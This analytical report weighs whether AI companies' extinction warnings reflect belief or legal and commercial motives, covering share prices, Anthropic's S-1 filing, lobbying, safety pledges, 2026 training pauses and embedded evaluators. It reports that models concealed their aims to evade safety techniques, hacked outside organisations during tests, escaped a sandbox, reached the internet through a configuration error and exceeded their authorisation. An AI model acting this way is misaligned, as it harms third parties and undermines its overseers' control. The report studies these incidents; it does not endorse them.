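Warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction can therefore move AI shares in opposite directions. An investor who already expects powerful AI will pay more for the shares if Dario Amodei convinces her that it will take her job, but less if he convinces her that it will cause human extinction. A warning of extinction may also persuade a sceptic that powerful AI is coming. If she moves from the table's first row to its third, AI shares become worth about 50% more to her. With the table's values, the warning would make the shares worth less to her than when she expected no leap only if she thought that roughly 90% or more of leaps would be fatal.

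The model shows that fear could raise share prices, but not that it has. Chen points to the high prices of technology shares, but investors might pay those prices simply because they expect large profits. The insurance motive would also raise the price of AI shares in general, so a company has little reason to accept the political damage from a warning that its rivals also profit from. Nvidia's shareholders, for example, would gain from Amodei's forecast about office jobs even while Jensen Huang was dismissing such warnings.

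### What share prices show about news of AI risks

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether such fears affect share prices. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. A program sorted these articles into topics, which Shen matched to the categories in a standard list of AI risks. Four categories had enough coverage to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

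Shen then measured how each company's shares moved when coverage in a category rose unexpectedly, and whether the shares that responded most positively earned higher average returns. Only coverage of misinformation had a reliable effect. A portfolio that bought the shares that responded most positively to this coverage, and sold those that responded least positively, earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than standard risk models predict.

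Coverage in this category peaked mainly when governments or companies announced AI policies, such as the EU AI Act. Shen therefore thinks this coverage tracks how clear future rules are. Shares that rise when policy becomes clearer offer little protection when policy is unclear, so investors want a higher return for holding them. Shen came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

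If investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, shares that rise on news of job losses should earn lower returns, because investors accept less profit in exchange for protection. Shen found no reliable evidence of this effect. That is only weak evidence against the theory, since the news category that included job losses also covered energy use and environmental damage, which could push the same shares the other way. Too few topics matched the category for AI safety failures to create a daily measure, so the study could not test how warnings of extinction affect share prices. The study period also ended before any frontier AI company had listed its shares.

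### What warnings have cost Anthropic

The harm that warnings do to a company is easier to document than the benefit. About half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* cites another 2025 study, which found that voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophes. If so, warnings about job losses, which might appeal most to investors, are also the most likely to anger voters.

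Angry voters can make it more expensive to run an AI company. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, by August 2026 candidates from both US parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements opposing data centres. Nearly 8% of campaign videos mentioned the subject, up from 1% a year earlier. But the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown talked about land, water and electricity prices, so people would probably have opposed data centres even if Amodei had never mentioned unemployment.

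Anthropic's warnings have also irritated the Trump administration, which wanted light regulation. Kirsten Martin of Carnegie Mellon University gave one reason in *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings*. When a major company accepts regulation, she said, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish", which weakens the claim that rules would harm every company.

The quarrel became expensive for Anthropic in February 2026, when President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The government had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the company had refused. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By June the department was moving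 work to other companies' models and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic drew the designation by refusing a customer's terms, and it might have avoided it by accepting them while continuing to warn about extinction. However, a federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. That ruling suggests that Anthropic's statements, as well as its refusal, contributed to the designation. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

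Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its position on safety could bring more trouble of this kind: "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists the forms this could take: investigations, selective enforcement, unfair treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect employees. Axios reported that the company nevertheless had no plans to change its behaviour, as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

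An executive who cared only about the share price would have had good reason to tone down the warnings by then. Amodei's persistence could mean that he thought customers and recruits valued his candour more than the government resented it, or that he thought the danger justified any harm to the company.

### Why revenue growth does not settle the question

Anthropic has grown quickly while warning about AI. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. In his October 2025 statement answering David Sacks, Amodei mentioned the company's growth alongside its record of deploying AI "thoughtfully and responsibly".

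These figures show that the warnings did not ruin the business, but not that they helped it. A better model gives customers more reason to buy and executives more reason to worry, so revenue and warnings can rise together even if neither affects the other. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* attributes much of the growth to Claude Code, a programming tool. A software company that buys Claude Code to save its engineers time would probably buy it regardless of what Amodei said about extinction.

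Slower growth is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, as Mowshowitz put it. The September warnings came in that quarter, but he blames the slower growth on disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled in October and November when customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Both companies' sales seem to have depended much more on the quality of their latest models than on their leaders' warnings.

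To isolate the effect of a warning, a researcher would need to compare similar customers who had and had not heard it, or ask customers why they signed or cancelled contracts. Nobody has published such a comparison. A company's sales staff may know the answer but have little reason to share it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The risk factors section of an S-1 lists what could harm the business or the investment. In September, Semafor had asked how the company's lawyers would handle extinction, and wrote in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) that "we might cause the end of civilization" was "a doozy of a risk factor".

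They took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had used 38 of more than 250 pages for its own listing in June, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the number of words in several technology companies' risk sections:

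| Company | Words on risk factors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of how dangerous the company thinks its product is. Few people see quantum computers as a threat to civilisation, yet Quantinuum, which builds them, wrote more than three times as much as Meta. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as losing staff, depending on a few large customers and paying for computing it doesn't end up needing.

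Anthropic wrote that there are concerns, including "within our organization", that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It thought the danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes.

Anthropic also admitted in the filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result". It said that because Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warned that insurers might not be able to cover a catastrophe, even if the whole industry combined its resources.

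Anthropic also gave details of the cybersecurity tests in which four of its models had hacked outsiders. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks.

### Why companies list every danger

US securities law gives a company strong reasons to mention a danger whether or not its leaders are worried about it. Investors who sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 over a material omission from a registration statement don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, although they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully.

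If Anthropic's shares fell 20% below the offer price after an AI disaster that the filing had not mentioned, investors could try to recover about $16 billion of the $81.3 billion they paid. A lawyer can add a paragraph about such a disaster in a few hours.

Past statements from Anthropic made it even harder to leave existential risk out of the filing. The State of AI observed before the filing that the subject had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for five years. Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Evan Hubinger had just told millions of people that AI could kill everyone. If the company had omitted the subject, a plaintiff's lawyer could have quoted both men in court.

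The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. In an invented example, a company in this position has a 99% chance of listing extinction as a risk if its leaders take the danger seriously, and a 90% chance if they privately think it absurd. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that the leaders were serious should raise that to only about 22% after reading the disclosure.

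The specific admissions are better evidence because they describe events that either happened or did not. Companies also take a legal risk if they present past events as mere possibilities. In 2023, a US appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as something that could happen when it already had.

Companies still have some choice about what to include in their filings. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, has warned about extinction for more than a decade, but if Mills is right, SpaceX's filing did not go as far as Anthropic's. Gizmodo found that SpaceX's prospectus mentioned a possible backlash from users or advertisers over offensive images made with Grok, but apparently not opposition to AI itself. Anthropic's lawyers may have been more careful, or its leaders may have insisted on saying more.

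Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic said too little about the dangers of AI in the filing. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an everyday technical problem, and understates what Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

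His reading is consistent with the 93 pages. A lawyer worried about lawsuits wants the company to mention a danger and cares little whether the passage is frightening, while a banker trying to sell the shares would prefer that it not be. One sentence about extinction that gives no probability and names no one who holds the view satisfies both, but investors would have learned much more from Hubinger's estimate.

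Anthropic was more willing to link other dangers of AI to its commercial prospects. It told investors that "the incredible economic value of AI may come with economic disruption", which it expected to exceed the disruption from earlier technologies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In their letter, the founders also presented the company as set up largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Anthropic thus presented danger in general to investors as a reason to choose the company, but put the possibility that its own models might cause a catastrophe among the legal warnings.

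### What investors did next

Investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic offered. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78 each, as Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The $83 price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic went ahead with the offering despite growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of tougher rules from a Democratic Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

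Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day, to $97.17. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, below the $83 offer price, but on 3 December they were about 45% above the offer price. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributed the early fall to doubts about AI spending and the large number of shares for sale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that investors also worried about insider selling and competition from open-weight models. None of these explanations involves Amodei's warnings.

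Investors' estimates before the listing followed a similar pattern. In early October, weeks after the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. The Paypers reports that they lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, then further when technology shares fell on 5 November. Warnings of extinction evidently did not stop investors from valuing Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars, but nobody knows whether they would have valued it more highly if its leaders had been silent.

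Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can measure how the price moves in the hours after a warning and compare that with how the share prices of similar companies move. They will need many warnings to find a small effect, because the shares gained nearly 50% between 24 November and 3 December. Amodei also repeats himself often, so investors may already have taken his views into account.

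OpenAI's IPO filing would allow another comparison if it were public. The company filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News's *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and the filing was still confidential on 24 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, would say only that it would "obviously consider" a future listing, in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*. US rules require a company to publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If OpenAI's lawyers describe extinction in much the same words as Anthropic's, readers will have more reason to attribute those words to fear of lawsuits than to either company's beliefs.

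## Whether the companies act on their warnings

Adding a sentence about extinction to a filing takes a lawyer little effort, so AI companies' actions are better evidence of what their leaders believe than their warnings are. Leaders who are worried should accept laws that restrict their own companies, keep their safety promises, and sometimes move more slowly or give up revenue.

### What they asked lawmakers for

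Sam Altman asked US senators to license advanced AI in May 2023, but OpenAI had already been asking European officials for lighter rules. The company argued in a September 2022 paper to those officials, which *Time* magazine published in June 2023, that the EU's AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties. It wanted those duties to fall on businesses that used a model for risky purposes. About a week after his Senate appearance, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, though he soon withdrew the remark.

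OpenAI's position favoured the makers of general-purpose models, most of them large, over the businesses that build on those models. It does not quite contradict what Altman told the senators, because he wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability. But OpenAI was asking for strict rules on models it had not yet built and lenient rules on those it was selling.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to bar the state from penalising companies before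 any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Dario Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he did not quite endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on few small firms, so OpenAI's opposition to it favoured large developers, as did Anthropic's amendments. Anthropic's final position favoured no developer, because the bill would have imposed new duties on both Anthropic and its main competitors.

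California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar European or federal arrangements, a change that would mostly have helped large companies.

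Supporting SB 53 committed Anthropic to few changes because it already published much of what the law requires, while a less open competitor had more to change. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can give the state one document and follow another.

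OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic also fund opposing political committees. Brockman is a leading donor to Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and wants one national framework instead of state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's position suits AI companies of every size, since even a start-up would rather obey one law than fifty. The candidates Public First Action supports would put most of the burden of regulation on large developers, including Anthropic. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations are not OpenAI's policy. But in November 2026 he and Altman signed an OpenAI essay calling for limits on superintelligence.

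In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws. On 9 September 2026, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules would suit AI companies if they replaced stricter state laws, but not if they added to them.

Amodei favors rules that are less convenient for his company. In passages of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic already faces a lawsuit over catastrophic risk, so his position on liability is one of the least self-serving that either company has taken.

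### The safety promises they made themselves

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI much cleverer than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

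The promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, spread over four years. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the total. A sceptic would say that OpenAI got good publicity on the day of the announcement and didn't have to give up anything until the researchers asked for chips. Unexpected demand for ChatGPT may also have left too few chips for both customers and researchers. But a company that gives up a safety promise whenever customers want the chips is putting sales first, even if the promise was sincere.

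Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei described "a good history of us sticking to our commitments" and contrasted it with the behaviour of some other companies. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer requires it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

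Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped training models while others raced ahead. Anthropic's new policy similarly argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

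The timing supports a more cynical explanation, that Anthropic dropped the rule when it was about to become burdensome. Earlier that February the company had released Claude Opus 4.6, which had "roughly reached" the limits Anthropic used to rule out a more dangerous level of skill at AI research. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its employees, who thought the model probably fell short of that level. The company still admitted it was uncertain. The old policy could have required Anthropic to stop if the employees had judged that the model reached that level, but the new one would seldom do so because, by Amodei's own account, the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

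### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training in 2026 than it had by making any promise. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects the decision to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

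On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that during the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their closed environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

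The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was OpenAI's most obvious sacrifice of revenue that autumn, because the model was almost ready to sell. But customers were using GPT-6.2 by November, so OpenAI probably lost only some weeks of sales.

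Fear of lawsuits could explain all these decisions even if nobody at OpenAI believed in extinction. Once the company knew that its agents had broken into another firm's systems, it would have looked reckless if it had carried on as before and they had done more damage. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them might sue. A lawnmower company would also stop production if it learned that its blades were flying off.

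Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points to a shortage of computing power. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. News of Altman discussing a joint pause with other companies broke the same week. A company short of chips gives up less when it stops training, since it can use those chips to serve customers. However, demand for Astra cannot explain the August pause, which came before Astra's launch.

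Anthropic's summer pause invites the same suspicion. After its models hacked outside organisations during tests, the company halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The pauses at both companies show that their leaders will slow down somewhat after an accident, but they are much weaker evidence that the leaders would do so for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

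### The three steps in "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's September essay asked companies to slow down before a worse accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that two things changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He proposed three steps:

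1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
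3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators, the one step in its CEO's three-step plan that does not slow AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public.

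In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition for money makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. He also notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei had not found a slowdown sensible before then, but the models had also become far more dangerous by that time, so the timing fits either self-interest or concern about the danger.

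In its October S-1 filing, Anthropic promised nothing beyond what was in the essay. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the company would admit evaluators but slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In his November essay, Amodei called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. The plan is compatible with that warning if people stay involved, but Anthropic has told investors that its future depends on getting closer to what its chief executive warns against.

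On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had gone further on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, so it is harder to attribute to fear of a lawsuit than OpenAI's pauses are. He also promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safeguards by January.

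Critics thought Anthropic was presenting an ordinary delay as a moral choice. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, points out that the company had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its prospectus and said the reason was to protect the model from theft. It quotes one sceptic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the result "heroic moral restraint". The earlier disclosure means Anthropic did not hide the delay from people buying its shares. It also suggests that at least part of the delay was for security work that a company with a valuable secret would want to do anyway.

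A six-week halt matters in this industry. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, so a six-week halt could now set it back about as much as a halt of nearly twelve weeks would have earlier. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Competitors did not wait, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Demis Hassabis had supported Amodei's call.

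Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. If it finished such a model every 90 days, the wait would keep each one out of that research for about a sixth of the time before the next arrived, and researchers could use the older model in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic could start using each model for this research only when the next one was ready, so the company has accepted a small part of the restriction he wants for everyone.

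The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes what the law would require:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
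- A government agency or a licensed third party would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

The last principle would cap AI capability for any company with weak safeguards. A leader seeking only protection from rivals would oppose such a cap. OpenAI proposed something similar the same day in an essay that Altman and Brockman signed, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company wants to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, though the limits could loosen as safety research improves. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give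 up human control of the future.

These requests commit the companies to little while no law is likely to pass soon. The new Congress will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump could veto a bill, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) points out. Some lawmakers think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei still considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Since February, Anthropic has had no published rule specifying what would lead it to that conclusion.

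### Who chooses the evaluators

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, objected in September that AI companies wanted to write the criteria for audits and choose the auditors themselves, and were not asking for more oversight by government agencies. Báo Quảng Ninh, a Vietnamese newspaper, carried his remarks to reporters. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this objection by giving government agencies power over testing, but the companies still choose their auditors until a law passes.

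On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

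Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic seems to agree in principle. Rules it has proposed, described by The Decoder, would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. The rules would also set up a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors to plants, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

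METR is a more independent choice. Six of its researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico, and within weeks METR published its finding about the speed of the company's progress. This is the clearest case of Anthropic beginning to keep a promise from the September essay. But Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The finding was also unlikely to hurt Anthropic's business, since investors may be pleased to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

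OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
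| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible groups, but says the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's essay. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge.

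OpenAI has also made its staff warier of talking to outsiders. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni later wrote that he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to far more.

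Both companies have tried to control what evaluators publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic then told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. Companies have reason to worry that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor. But the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the danger.

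Even with full access, evaluators could not settle every question about safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to predict from a test how a model will behave outside it. If evaluators can risk displeasing a company, they can more easily check whether it does what it says.

METR and Redwood faced that problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, because they found gaps in the records and received a fuller set only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they said that when deciding what to write and what to leave out, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

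## Industries that knew of a danger and denied it

AI companies still decide most of what outsiders can read about their unreleased models. Cigarette makers and the oil company Exxon once had similar control over their own research, but lost it when lawsuits, leaks and reporters made their internal documents public. Historians can now compare what people in those companies knew with what the companies told the public.

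### What cigarette makers knew

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies confirmed the link in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies responded by turning to John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill convinced them to pay for science instead of shunning it, so that they could draw more attention to researchers who doubted the link. In 1954, they and Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

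The companies announced the committee that January in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not harmful.

Some of the cigarette companies' own scientists already disagreed with the companies' denials. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and found that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry visited American laboratories, including those of cigarette companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was "overwhelming"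 and the contrary evidence "scant".

Scientists outside the companies had reached the same conclusion by then. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded in 1957 that smoking was a cause of lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". Teague had worked from published papers that any doctor could read. The companies' scientists knew much more about the cancer risk than most smokers, but little that independent experts didn't also know.

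Tobacco companies were even further ahead of health officials on addiction. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 still called smoking a habit, and no Surgeon General's report called nicotine addictive until 1988, 25 years after Yeaman's memo.

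### What they told the public

A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo summed up the strategy as "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as the best way to compete with the facts the public had already heard. To keep people smoking, the company only had to keep the question of safety open, not prove that cigarettes were safe.

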